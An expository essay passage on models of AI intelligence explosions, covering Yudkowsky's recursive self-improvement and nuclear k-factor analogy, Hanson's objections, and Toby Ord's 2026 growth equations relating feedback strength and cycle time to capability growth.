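People have so far added to their knowledge much faster than they have changed their brains. Yudkowsky expected artificial intelligence to be different because a program could rewrite the part of itself that does the searching. It could change every level of its own operation except those fixed by things like the computer's hardware and the laws of physics. A single change to its code could both add to its stored results and improve its ability to find more.

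That doesn't guarantee rapid progress. Yudkowsky's simplest example is an optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. If it processes its own code, it becomes faster too. But it still makes the same kinds of changes, so running it on itself again achieves nothing more. He also expected a weak AI to make no progress at improving itself, just as a chimpanzee would make none if told to rewrite its own brain.

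Hanson also argued that a system's ability to change everything about itself does not give it the wisdom to make useful changes. He compared a mind to a city, whose success depends on getting a great many details right, and nobody understands all of them well enough to redesign the whole thing at once. He therefore expected minds to improve mostly through many small gains, even if they did the work themselves.

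In 2013 Yudkowsky described the possible outcomes using *k*, a number from nuclear physics. In a pile of uranium, *k* is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if *k* is below one and grows if it is above one. For an AI, the corresponding number would be how much further improvement each improvement leads to.

In his pessimistic case, returns grow only with the logarithm of the work. With base-2 logarithms, a million units of work would yield about 20 units of improvement. Reinvesting those 20 units would raise the total work to 1,000,020, which still yields about 20. In the middle case, *k* is slightly above one, as it seems to have been for the world economy, and AI gradually speeds up growth. In the third case, *k* is well above one and each improvement quickly leads to larger ones.

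The speed of growth also depends on how long each cycle takes. In the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. It grew so slowly because a small share of the neutrons emerged after a delay. With the same *k* but no delayed neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

Toby Ord makes this delay central in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). By then AI systems were already helping to write code for new AI systems and run experiments on them, and companies were talking about giving them more of the work of building their successors. Ord starts from an equation that many recent models use:

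rate of growth in *A* = *k* × *A*^*r*

Here *A* is some measure of an AI system's capability, and *k* is a constant, unlike Yudkowsky's *k*. The exponent *r* describes the strength of the feedback. If *r* is 0, capability grows by the same amount every year, because having more of it doesn't speed up growth. If *r* is 1, growth is exponential. If *r* is greater than 1, the equation makes capability infinite at a definite date, which Ord takes as a sign that something outside the model would have to intervene before then.

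Ord argues that even very strong feedback can't make capability infinite by any date if every cycle takes a fixed time. If building a successor always takes a year, only five cycles fit into five years, and capability is still finite however much each cycle adds. But if the first cycle takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many cycles fit into two years. Capability would then have no upper limit even if each cycle added the same amount. In practice, the cycles would stop getting shorter at some point.

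Several of these models avoid the problem of measuring intelligence by letting *A* stand for computational efficiency, or how much work an AI system gets out of each unit of computing. The amount of AI labor is then the amount of computing, *C*, multiplied by *A*. Some economists' models of research add two effects that slow progress down. Doubling the number of researchers less than doubles their output, because they duplicate work, and new ideas become harder to find as people use up the easy ones. If the exponent for the first effect is *λ* and the exponent for the second is *β*, then

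*r* = 1 + *λ* − *β*

With *λ* at 0.8 and *β* at 0.5, *r* is 1.3, and the feedback is strong enough for the equation's solution to reach infinity in finite time. If *β* is 0.9 instead, *r* is 0.9, and growth is slower than exponential.

In these models, *A* is the accumulated result of past research and also determines how much research the system can do with its computers. Ord points out that growth in *A* is an explosion of labor and not necessarily of intelligence, because more efficient programs could simply run more copies of an equally capable researcher. *A* and the rate of research would both rise, but each copy would be no better than before at solving a problem in the same time. Switching off half the computers would slow research immediately, but the programs would keep all their improvements.
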